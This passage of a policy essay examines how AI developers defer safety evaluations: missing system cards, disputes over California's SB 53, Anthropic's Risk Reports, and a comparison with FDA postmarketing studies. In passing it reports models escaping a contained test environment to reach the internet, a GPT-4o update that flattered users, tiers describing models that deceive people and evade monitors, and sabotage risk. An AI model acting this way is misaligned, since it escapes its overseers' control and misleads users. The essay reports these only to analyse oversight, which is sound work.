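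They inferred that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous uses, including biological research and cyberattacks. None of the five benchmarks measures those capabilities directly. The table also lacks the most important comparison here, between Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the two score about the same, the Thinking card is enough.

They found their evidence on that point by accident, in the previous generation of models. They had meant to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro instead, at a cost of $6,000, and noticed that Pro did much better. On questions about scientific figures, Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did with them. OpenAI had published no card for GPT-5.2 Pro either, so they had nothing to check the result against. GPT-5.2 Pro came out 56 days before Opus 4.6, and they thought it had probably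 been the best model for some biology tasks throughout that time.

They then corrected the post after readers pointed out that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that runs it several times in parallel and picks the best answer. Other people had raised the problem with o3-pro in 2025.

OpenAI does not seem to have explained why GPT-5.4 Pro has no card, but comments under the post quote its reasoning for earlier Pro models. OpenAI referred users of o3-pro to the o3 card because the two share an "underlying model". It also treated its tests of GPT-5 as "strong proxies" for that model's Pro setting, except in biology. It ran its biology tests on the Pro setting because GPT-5 was close to the "High" threshold in that area and parallel computing can raise scores.

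Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, objected to the lack of a system card for o3-pro. He argued that developers call these documents system cards because the model "isn't the only thing that matters". He thought that if OpenAI had decided full tests weren't worth the time, it should have said so.

If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten parallel attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The real gain is smaller, because the software has to pick out the right answer. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, Epoch AI measured a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade* reports the same score for the ordinary model at its highest effort setting, given ten attempts at each problem.

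Readers can judge whether a sibling's card covers a Pro variant partly by how the developer scored repeated attempts. If a task counted as solved when any of many attempts succeeded, as in Anthropic's hacking challenges, the score already includes most of the gain from parallel running. If the developer reported the average of single attempts, the Pro variant could score far higher. OpenAI's argument is stronger for behaviour tests, since the weights are the same and users could already run the ordinary model many times.

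Mahajan and the co-author thought it "highly unlikely" that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters also cover it. They wanted a small independent team to run a standard set of safety tests on every major model released without a substantial card. The remaining problem was disclosure, which OpenAI could have fixed with two sentences in the Thinking card. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* reports that Pro cost twelve times as much as the ordinary model through the API, so OpenAI evidently thought the difference was worth paying for. A developer's price list is a good place to look for such variants. Any model on it that has no card and isn't mentioned in another model's card needs an explanation.

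### A risk category missing from the card

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework. The new document is the one California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and it also summarises OpenAI's safety rules for European regulators. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

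For three of these, OpenAI defined tiers from 1 to 3. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably escape detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI defined no tiers for harmful manipulation. It called its approach there "exploratory" and thought that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

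The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, compared the framework with the cards OpenAI published afterwards. In September 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had published no tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, but that has no category for loss of control. The allegation came at an awkward time for OpenAI, which had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. In August it had asked for California's law to go further than reporting, as Fortune (2026) noted.

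SB 53 lets companies choose most of their own rules, but as Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston said, "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this view, the Preparedness ratings are the assessment, and the tiers restate it for regulators.

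Translating OpenAI's ratings into tiers works reasonably well for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", its highest level, which covers models that can carry out advanced attacks on their own, and Tier 3 describes much the same ability. For loss of control, there is no rating to translate. Astra's card has long sections of relevant evidence on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and evades monitors, including contributions from outside testers. But outsiders cannot tell from these whether OpenAI considers Astra a Tier 1 or a Tier 2 model, even though escaping detection is part of what separates the two.

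The framework's wording gives OpenAI some leeway. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and warns that the loss-of-control tiers may change substantially, except for the part about AI improving itself. In the chapter on risk assessment, it commits to reviewing the tiers and documenting why it accepts the remaining risk, but it could do both without publishing them. This wording may be enough to defend OpenAI in court, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how risky the model is. OpenAI could easily have added a provisional tier with a paragraph of reasons.

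SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so three releases could cost OpenAI $3 million if a court counted each as one violation. No enforcement action appears to have become public by early December 2026. OpenAI's next major card, for GPT-6.2 in November, still sorts dangerous abilities by the Preparedness categories. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models in that card are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is rated High for self-improvement.

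### When OpenAI said its own wording was ambiguous

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February 2026 about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

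*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had explained this in the model's card. It concluded from "proxy evaluations" and the judgement of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability.

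OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was still working on better tests. Its decision to leave out the safeguards therefore depended on an assessment it could not yet do properly. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, which makes the conclusion look doubtful. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

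OpenAI probably weakened its case by clarifying the rule in the card for the first model the rule affected. If it had amended the framework a month earlier, the Midas Project would have had to argue about autonomy alone. Still, OpenAI handled this better than it handled the missing tiers, because it stated a conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex and gave reasons that critics could dispute.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny any investigation, so the lack of news since then does not mean the state has cleared OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project has also argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the same law by failing to publish a transparency report.

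### Reports that come out separately

A developer may also move its overall judgement of risk into a separate document. Anthropic began to do this with Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. On 28 October, 159 days after the release, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users or developer. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

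Anthropic was not required to write this report on Opus 4, and did so as practice for obligations that its policy might impose on later models. Anthropic (2025) described the report as not "load-bearing", because Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research that would have made its argument necessary. Its evidence stops at 20 August, more than two months before publication. That is acceptable for a pilot, but a reader who relied on the report in November would already have been using Opus 4.1.

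More reports followed in 2026, including Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Report | Published | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 | 28 October 2025 | 159 days after the model |
| Report on Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Same month as the model |
| First periodic Risk Report | February 2026 | First under version 3 of the policy |
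| Update on Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Same day as the model |
| Second periodic Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | Covers models up to 15 July |

Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than any model it has already publicly analysed.

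Anthropic has kept the promises that outsiders can easily check. The August report came out less than six months after the February one, and exactly 30 days after its coverage date. The next is due by mid-February 2027. The 30-day promise about internal models is harder to check, because the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches a private conclusion. In August the company disclosed "Model 2", a model more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release. Outsiders would need the date of that conclusion to know whether the company disclosed the model on time.

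Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke earlier promises by adopting the new version, and that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. A developer can change a promise before it falls due. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, so a reader needs the version in force on the day a model was released.

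Under a periodic schedule, a new model can go months without appearing in a Risk Report. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, nine days after the coverage date of the August report, so that report did not have to include it. The next one could come out as late as 205 days after the release, months after Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, came out in September. The system card for Opus 5 covers most of the same material, but the policy reserves some topics for Risk Reports, such as whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks.

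The reports have been worth waiting for, though. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In April, Anthropic had called the overall risk very low, but higher than for its previous models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) puts the August report at 186 pages. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that such reports would be useful, changed his mind after reading it. A card written for one launch is a less natural place for a company to admit that it had underestimated a risk across all its models.

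An outside review is less certain. Anthropic must get one only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and has redactions serious enough to stop readers from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request a review at any time. It had not done so for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

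### Safeguards in place of an answer

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model could help non-experts make a biological weapon, which is roughly the threshold it now calls CB-1. Its policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for models that could. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action", having ruled out the need for the next level up. It had also ruled out the need for ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time with ordinary protections.

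There is a strong case for adding filters before there is proof that they are needed. Trials with human participants take months, and a developer that waited for the results would leave the model unprotected in the meantime. The filters also had a measurable effect. Without them, Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 98.43% of clearly harmful prompts. Anthropic then reran the biology prompts with the filters on, and they blocked every harmful answer. OpenAI has adopted the same practice, and its Frontier Governance Framework mentions treating models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

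However, "provisional" suggests that an answer will follow, and Anthropic has not published a firm one. In August 2025 it released Opus 4.1 under ASL-3, again as a precaution, and referred readers to the Claude 4 card for the reasons. In the autumn of 2026 it was still "treating" Opus 5.5 "as having CB-1 capabilities". Anthropic argues that the exact answer matters less once the safeguards are on, which is fair for its own filters, but other people need the answer too. For example, users can remove the safeguards from models with downloadable weights, so a government deciding what to do about those models would like to know whether models of this ability help beginners.

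The approach also depends on the safeguards being on. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed running 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the extra danger was probably limited. But Anthropic had not established the model's ability, and for those exchanges it also lacked the filters that were supposed to make that unnecessary.

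Precautions also become harder to take at higher thresholds. Anthropic put broader filters on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, even though it had concluded that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2, the threshold for helping to develop new weapons. These filters also block some useful biology research. To protect a model that had reached CB-2, Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need security that stops well-funded attackers from stealing the weights, and it does not promise to achieve this on its own. A developer that can't take the precautions required past a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that its model hasn't reached it. Evidence of a model's ability matters most at those higher thresholds, so a habit of leaving the question open at lower ones is poor preparation.

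### Wording that signals a deferral

Some cards don't mention that an assessment was deferred, and a reader can find this out only by comparing documents. The developer's price list may include models that no card covers. Its safety framework may list a risk that has no heading in the card. An older version of the framework may contain a promise that the current one lacks.

Others show up in stock phrases. These are not signs of bad faith, and a developer that uses them is often being more open than one that leaves the subject out. They do show where to look next:

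| Wording | What the developer may have put off | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "incremental improvements", "no further testing is necessary" | Human trials, expert red teaming, outside tests | Which model last had them, and the total gain since |
| "same underlying model", "strong proxies" | Tests of a variant that uses more computing power | Whether scores count the best of many attempts or the average |
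| "the same conclusion applies", "remain relevant" | A separate assessment of this model | Any area where it beats the model that had the assessment |
| "not at the frontier", "not a frontier model" | The slower tests, or the whole card | Which models the developer compared it with |
| "where appropriate and practicable", "exploratory" | A whole category of risk | Whether the card gives a rating for that category |
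| "proxy evaluations", "in conjunction with" | A direct test of the ability in question | Which safeguards the developer left out as a result |
| "precautionary", "provisional", "cannot rule out", "treating it as" | The answer on whether the model has crossed a threshold | Whether a study is under way, and whether the safeguards cover every user |
| "pilot", "as practice", "not load-bearing" | A report that the developer is obliged to write | Which future model would make it compulsory |
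| "forthcoming", "coming soon", "at regular cadences" | The report itself | Whether there is a date, and a saved copy of the promise |

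## Comparing these promises with drug postmarketing commitments

When an AI developer writes that a safety report is "forthcoming", usually nobody outside the company records the promise. The developer can also delete it, as Google did with its line about regular reports on dangerous capabilities. American drug makers also postpone some testing until after launch, but the FDA records what each company still has to do, sets dates for the work and publishes the company's progress.

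### How the FDA sets up a study

The FDA approves a drug when it judges, mainly from trials on patients, that the benefits outweigh the risks. Some questions usually remain. A one-year trial cannot reveal a harm that takes five years to appear, and the company may not have tested the drug on children. The FDA therefore often attaches further studies to an approval.

Some of these studies are commitments, which the company agrees to in writing, and others are requirements, which rest on a statute or regulation. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives four situations in which the agency can impose one:

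- The drug has a known serious risk to measure, a warning sign to follow up, or data suggesting a serious risk that nobody has yet identified. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2007.
- The company has not studied the drug properly in children. The FDA often lets these studies wait so that adults can have the drug sooner.
- The FDA approved the drug early, for a serious disease, because of a measurement that it expected to predict a benefit to patients. This is called accelerated approval, and the company then has to confirm the benefit.
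- Nobody could ethically test the drug's effectiveness on people, as with some treatments for chemical or radiological attacks, so the FDA relied on animal studies. The human study waits for an emergency that may never come.

FDA reviewers have to justify letting a study follow a drug's approval instead of preceding it. In the agency's 2012 file for the weight-loss drug Belviq, they had to do this on a form with reasons to tick, including "unmet need", "life-threatening condition" and "long-term data needed".

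The company usually proposes a timetable, and the reviewers check that it would produce an answer soon enough. The agreed dates go into the FDA's letter to the company. According to the FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2023), a draft guide to how the agency treats missed deadlines, there are generally three:

1. **Final protocol submission.** By this date the company has sent the FDA a complete plan for the study and revised it in response to the FDA's comments.
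2. **Study completion.** The last participant has the last check-up in the plan.
3. **Final report submission.** The company sends the FDA the full results.

A missed protocol date is the earliest warning of trouble, sometimes years before any results are due. The date also requires the company to settle the study design with the FDA before it has data that might tempt it to change the question.

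The company must report on each unfinished study every year, within 60 days of the anniversary of the drug's approval. The regulation, reproduced in the eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports*, requires the company to describe the study specifically enough to tell it apart from any other. The company must also give the original schedule and the latest revision, the number of patients enrolled out of the number planned, and the reasons for any change. For drugs with accelerated approval, the U.S. Code's *Reports of postmarketing studies* requires a report about every 180 days instead.

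The company also assigns the study a status:

| Status | Meaning | How the FDA counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has enrolled, and the planned start date has not passed | Open, on schedule |
| Ongoing | The study is keeping to its original schedule or ahead of it | Open, on schedule |
| Submitted | The FDA has the final report but has not yet ruled on it | Open, on schedule |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule | Open, off schedule |
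| Terminated | The company stopped early and has not sent a final report | Open, off schedule |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has accepted that the company did what it promised | Closed |
| Released | The FDA has told the company in writing that it no longer has to do the study | Closed |

Drug makers choose among five other statuses for a postmarketing study, but only the FDA can mark one "fulfilled" or "released". A drug maker therefore cannot declare its own promise kept, or drop it without the FDA's agreement.

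The FDA measures delays against the original schedule, even when it accepts that a company needs more time. The main exception is that the FDA can formally extend deadlines for studies on children. A late study can also lose its "delayed" label if it catches up in the next phase.

The FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* pages explain how to search the public database of postmarketing studies by company, product or status. The FDA updates the database every three months. Each record has the study's number, description and status, and usually the final report's due date. Records of delayed and terminated studies also include the company's explanation or a note that the company gave none.

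The database is less useful as a historical archive, because the FDA removes records within a year of closing them. It also leaves out the final reports, so anyone who wants to read one has to ask the company or file a freedom-of-information request. The FDA may refuse the request or black out parts of the report.

### Belviq's record

The FDA approved Belviq, the first new weight-loss drug in 13 years, in the summer of 2012. *Arena's Belviq Avoids a REMS, But Saddled With Six Postmarket Studies* (FDAnews, 2012) reported that the drug's maker, Arena Pharmaceuticals, had to carry out six studies after approval. Five were on children of different ages. The sixth was a long-term trial of the drug's effects on the heart and blood vessels. Arena hoped to start that trial by mid-2013, and it was due to finish in 2018.

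The entry for one of the children's studies shows how precise these obligations are:

| Item | Entry in the 2012 file |
|---|---|
| Study | Trial of how the bodies of patients aged 12 to 17 process the drug |
| Legal basis | Pediatric Research Equity Act |
| Purpose | To help choose doses for a later safety and effectiveness study |
| Final protocol | 31 March 2013 |
| Study completion | 31 December 2013 |
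| Final report | 30 March 2014 |

The studies in children fell behind schedule. In 2016 the FDA approved Belviq XR, a longer-acting version. According to a copy of the approval letter held by PharmaCompass, a pharmaceutical data service, study 1900-4 was a year-long trial in children aged 7 to 11, with a final report due on 30 April 2021. The company could not begin it until the FDA had reviewed the results of two earlier studies. But the company and the FDA were still discussing the protocol for study 1900-3, and the FDA referred to a "Missed Milestone" letter it had already sent.

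The heart trial led to Belviq's withdrawal because of a possible cancer risk, not heart problems. On 14 January 2020, the FDA warned the public in *Safety clinical trial shows possible increased risk of cancer* (2020) that the results suggested a higher risk of cancer, but said that the cause was uncertain and that it could not yet conclude the drug was responsible. On 13 February it asked Eisai, which by then owned Belviq, to withdraw the drug. Eisai asked the FDA to cancel the approval the same day.

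By then, more than seven years had passed since the FDA approved the drug, a long time for patients to take it with an undetected cancer risk. But in 2012 the FDA had required a large trial with a deadline, and that trial uncovered a danger it wasn't designed to find. If Arena had merely promised to "continue studying the drug's safety", it might never have run a trial big enough to detect the problem.

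### How many studies run late

On 30 September 2024, 489 of the 1,636 open requirements (30%) were off schedule, as were 79 of the 386 open commitments (20%). The FDA counts a study as on schedule if its start date has not yet arrived, which was true of 616 requirements. Of the other 1,020, 48% were off schedule. However, the totals leave out every study that the FDA has already marked "fulfilled" or "released", which raises the off-schedule percentages.

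Companies do better on the studies that no law requires, most likely because the requirements include harder studies. More than half of the off-schedule requirements, 252 of 489, were studies on children, who are difficult to recruit for trials.

If a company misses a deadline for a safety requirement without good cause, the FDA can send a warning letter, charge it with selling a misbranded drug, or seek a fine. The fine can reach $10 million in a single proceeding if the company persists after a written notice.

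In its draft guide, the FDA says it will generally accept that a company had "good cause" for missing a date only if the problem led directly to the delay, was outside the company's control, and could not reasonably have been foreseen when the company agreed to the timetable. A rival treatment that makes patients reluctant to join the trial may qualify, but a lack of money or staff time, or the departure of the employee responsible, does not.

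These penalties don't apply to voluntary commitments, for which the FDA relies mostly on publicity. If a company misses the deadline for an agreed study, the statute requires the FDA to announce on its website that the company did not complete it. If the FDA found the company's reasons unsatisfactory, it must announce that too.

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to review its 1,636 outstanding postmarketing studies each year until none remained open. *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that 34 were still open in late 2024. Many of the others never produced an answer. Of the 1,553 studies that the FDA's main drug centre oversees, companies had fulfilled 1,119, and the FDA had released them from 406, or about a quarter.

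### The comparison, feature by feature

The table sets a drug study beside an AI developer's promise of later evaluation, and notes where a requirement is stronger than a commitment:

| | Drug postmarketing study | AI developer's promise of later evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release? | The FDA, after reviewing the trials | The developer |
| Does the promise name the test? | Yes, with a number and a specific description | Sometimes; Google promised "reports", without naming the tests |
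| Does it have a date? | Yes, usually three | Rarely; Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are an exception |
| Who tracks it? | The FDA, in a public database | Journalists, campaign groups and readers who saved the original page |
| Does the product stay the same? | Mostly; the company must report manufacturing changes, and the larger ones need an application to the FDA | Often not; the developer can retrain or replace the model without asking anyone |
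| What follows a miss? | A public record of the delay, and possible fines for safety requirements | Bad publicity, and in California a possible penalty if the promise is in the developer's published safety framework |

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to the drug model because they have a defined subject and a deadline, and outsiders can check whether the company met the deadline. But Anthropic set these requirements itself and can change them. A drug company can also ask for a later date, though its study will normally still be listed as "delayed" relative to the original date.

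California's SB 53 holds a large developer to the safety framework it publishes, but a promise in a blog post or a system card may have no legal backing. California is still working out how to apply the law, and Ziosi et al. (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to influence AI policy well beyond California. SB 53 doesn't currently provide a searchable public list of unfinished evaluations, as the FDA does for drugs.

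AI models change much more after release than drugs do after approval. A drug company that makes a significant change to its manufacturing has to send the FDA an application with data on the effects. It can normally start selling the changed product 30 days later, unless the FDA tells it to wait for approval, and the FDA can order the company to stop if it rejects the application. Genzyme faced a stricter version of this process when it moved production of Myozyme to larger vessels. A patient who reads the results of a postmarketing study can therefore be fairly confident that they apply to the drug in the pharmacy. OpenAI, by contrast, replaced its o1 model with an improved version after 12 days, without needing anyone's permission. A fuller evaluation of the launch version, published a few months later, would have described a model that most users no longer had.

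### Where the comparison is too kind to AI developers

Drug trials take years mainly because diseases take years to develop. A two-week trial cannot show whether a drug damages the heart over five years. Most AI evaluations take days or weeks, and even the slowest, the trials with human participants, are far shorter than the heart trial for Belviq. An AI developer can therefore rarely claim that it needs long-term data, and its reason for testing after release is usually that it does not want to wait.

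Hardly any of the common excuses would pass the FDA's "good cause" test. An OpenAI employee blamed the pace of progress for the company's failure to retest o1, but OpenAI sets much of that pace and could easily have foreseen the problem.

The word "commitment" also suggests that someone independent has already judged the main evidence. When a drug company promises a postmarketing study, the FDA has reviewed the trials, weighed the benefits against the risks and decided that the remaining questions can wait. An AI developer may be putting off the main evidence itself. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 days before it published any results on dangerous capabilities, and GPT-5.4 Pro had no system card. The closest equivalent in medicine would be a company that decided for itself that a new drug was safe, put it on sale and published its main safety trial a month later.

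Some deferrals don't deserve this criticism. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before settling the question about biological weapons, but it had published extensive tests, and its extra protections reduced the danger of guessing wrong. This arrangement is much closer to what the FDA allows, except that Anthropic approved it itself and set no date for an answer.

Developers also replace models so quickly that a promised evaluation can become pointless before it is finished. Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after 42 days. If a model is replaced that soon, its developer may have little reason to finish a fuller evaluation promised within three months. Drug makers' promised studies can also stop mattering, but the company has to convince the FDA of that, and the public record then changes to "released", while an AI developer can just stop working on the evaluation.

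The evaluation would often still have been worth finishing. Businesses may keep using an older model through the API for months after its successor comes out. If the two models share a base model, a dangerous ability in the first is probably also in the second. The developer should at least have to explain why the old result no longer matters.

### Where it is too harsh

A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix or remove it far faster than a drug maker can recall a drug. It can tighten the filters, rewrite the system prompt or switch back to an older version within hours. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI began withdrawing a GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, because the update had made the model flatter users.

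Drugs can take years to remove from the market, as Makena shows. In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, based mainly on one trial. It required the company to confirm the benefit in a second trial, which had begun in November 2009, according to a timeline by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Even so, the two required studies were not due until 2016 and 2018, and the deadlines later moved back by two years. The second trial found that Makena did not reduce repeat premature births.

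Covis Pharma, which then owned Makena, did not offer to withdraw the drug until March 2023. BioCentury's *Makena shows why FDA wants confirmatory trials started before accelerated approval* (2023) reported that it had earned more than $1.5 billion by then. A developer that serves its own model can reasonably argue that releasing it with a question still open is less dangerous than approving a drug with a question still open.

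Being able to act quickly helps only if someone discovers the problem, which was the purpose of the postponed evaluation. Withdrawing a model also cannot take back information it has already given users, such as instructions for making a weapon. Models on other companies' servers may also take longer to remove. Claude 3 Haiku stayed on Amazon's service for months after Anthropic retired it, though that was a routine retirement, not an emergency.

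Some risks become visible only when many people use a model. Testers cannot foresee everything that hundreds of millions of users will ask, or how talking to a chatbot every day for a year will affect a person. For such questions, evidence gathered after release is often better than laboratory evidence. OpenAI takes a similar view of harmful manipulation.

AI developers are also better placed than drug makers to collect this evidence. A pharmaceutical company learns about many side effects only if a doctor or patient reports them. An AI company can, within the limits of its privacy rules, search conversations for failures and measure how common they are. It would be unfair to treat a promise to do this as an admission that the model was released too soon. The developer should still say what it will measure and when it will publish the results. Otherwise, it could describe any routine monitoring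 as a safety study.

These arguments mostly don't hold for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When Belviq came off the market, the FDA told patients how to dispose of leftover pills. Supplies of a withdrawn drug eventually run out, but a model's weights can be copied indefinitely. The developer cannot add a filter to copies it does not control, and users can train away the model's safeguards. So if a test after release reveals a serious danger, the developer has no effective way to respond. A developer that publishes its weights should therefore finish its tests for the most dangerous abilities first, even if a company hosting the same model could reasonably wait.

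### The argument over an FDA for AI

The published debate is mainly about whether a government agency should have to approve AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers might need a licence to deploy the most advanced models widely. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, which collects arguments on both sides, quotes their comparison with aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It also includes a January 2022 poll they cited, in which 52% supported an FDA-like regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

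Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, took up the idea of FDA-style approval for AI in October 2026, according to Shibu's *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), says Hinton argued that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it can launch a new medicine, which takes work costing about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least the same obligation. OpenAI had recently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. That decision shows that a developer will sometimes hold a model back, but the choice was OpenAI's alone.

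Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly because the product to be approved is hard to define and nobody knows the range of possible harms well enough to give them probabilities. They also noted that harm can spread beyond the user, and that responsibility is divided among the companies that build, adapt and deploy a model. They did not reject approval altogether, and thought that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of regulation might overcome some of these problems.

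*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell, is more optimistic and describes how approval could work. It still recommends several steps for governments to take before they apply an approval system to frontier models.

The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the AI industry, suggested that the FDA's approach works best for AI with a specific use. A regulator can test whether an AI tool for reading X-rays is safe and effective, but it would struggle to list in advance every harm that a general-purpose model might cause. The institute thought financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, might be a better guide for general-purpose models. At a minimum, it wanted developers to document their models, including the training data, so that others could evaluate the products built on them.

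These doubts apply to postmarketing commitments as well as to approval. A useful promise must identify the product, and a name such as "GPT-5" can cover several models. The difficulty of foreseeing harms is less of an obstacle, and may even be a reason for studies after release. The FDA's safety requirements exist partly to find unknown serious risks.

Critics of approval worry most about delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that models often last only 10 to 15 months, and that a drug has one specific use while a model has countless safe ones. Holding back a model could delay medical research and the discovery of security flaws, which might do more harm than delaying a treatment. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* adds that officials who don't understand a new technology tend to demand unnecessary tests to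 protect themselves from blame.

Delay has real drawbacks, and the FDA lets some studies wait until after approval partly for that reason. But this argument is much weaker against a public register of unfinished evaluations, because a developer could still release its model on the planned day and would only have to list the evaluations it hadn't finished.

The short life of models is a bigger problem for such a register. Drug companies report to the FDA once a year. On that schedule, the first report on a model that lasted 12 months would be due at about the time the developer retired it. AI developers would have to report every few weeks, but an evaluation that takes two weeks needs very little reporting.

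A different objection is that politicians could abuse the power to approve models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in July that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies that were out of political favour, and that this would be particularly dangerous for a technology people use to express themselves. It was also sceptical of the White House's June 2026 executive order, which set up a nominally voluntary evaluation process. Yet in another article it conceded that the FDA has an established process, must base its decisions on technical grounds and answers to Congress, and it thought the White House's improvised approach to AI had none of these safeguards.

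A register that only records promises would give officials less power to abuse, since they could not block a release. They could still treat companies unfairly, for instance by pursuing one company's late studies and ignoring another's. The FDA limits this danger by applying published definitions to every company and making the results public so that anyone can compare them.

Others want someone besides a government agency to do the checking. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator controlled by the White House. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American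 stockbrokers under government supervision.

Either kind of body could keep a register like the FDA's without deciding which models may be released. It would need access to the developer's results, because otherwise it could confirm that a report had appeared but not that the promised work had been done properly. It would also need the authority to close an entry, so that a developer could not mark its own evaluation complete. A weakness of industry supervision is that the companies under scrutiny may pay for it and supply its staff. The FDA has this problem too. In August 2024 the AI Now Institute criticised the agency's reliance on company fees and the steady movement of staff between it and the industry, though the institute's report otherwise found much to learn from the FDA.

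## Setting terms for tests that will finish after release

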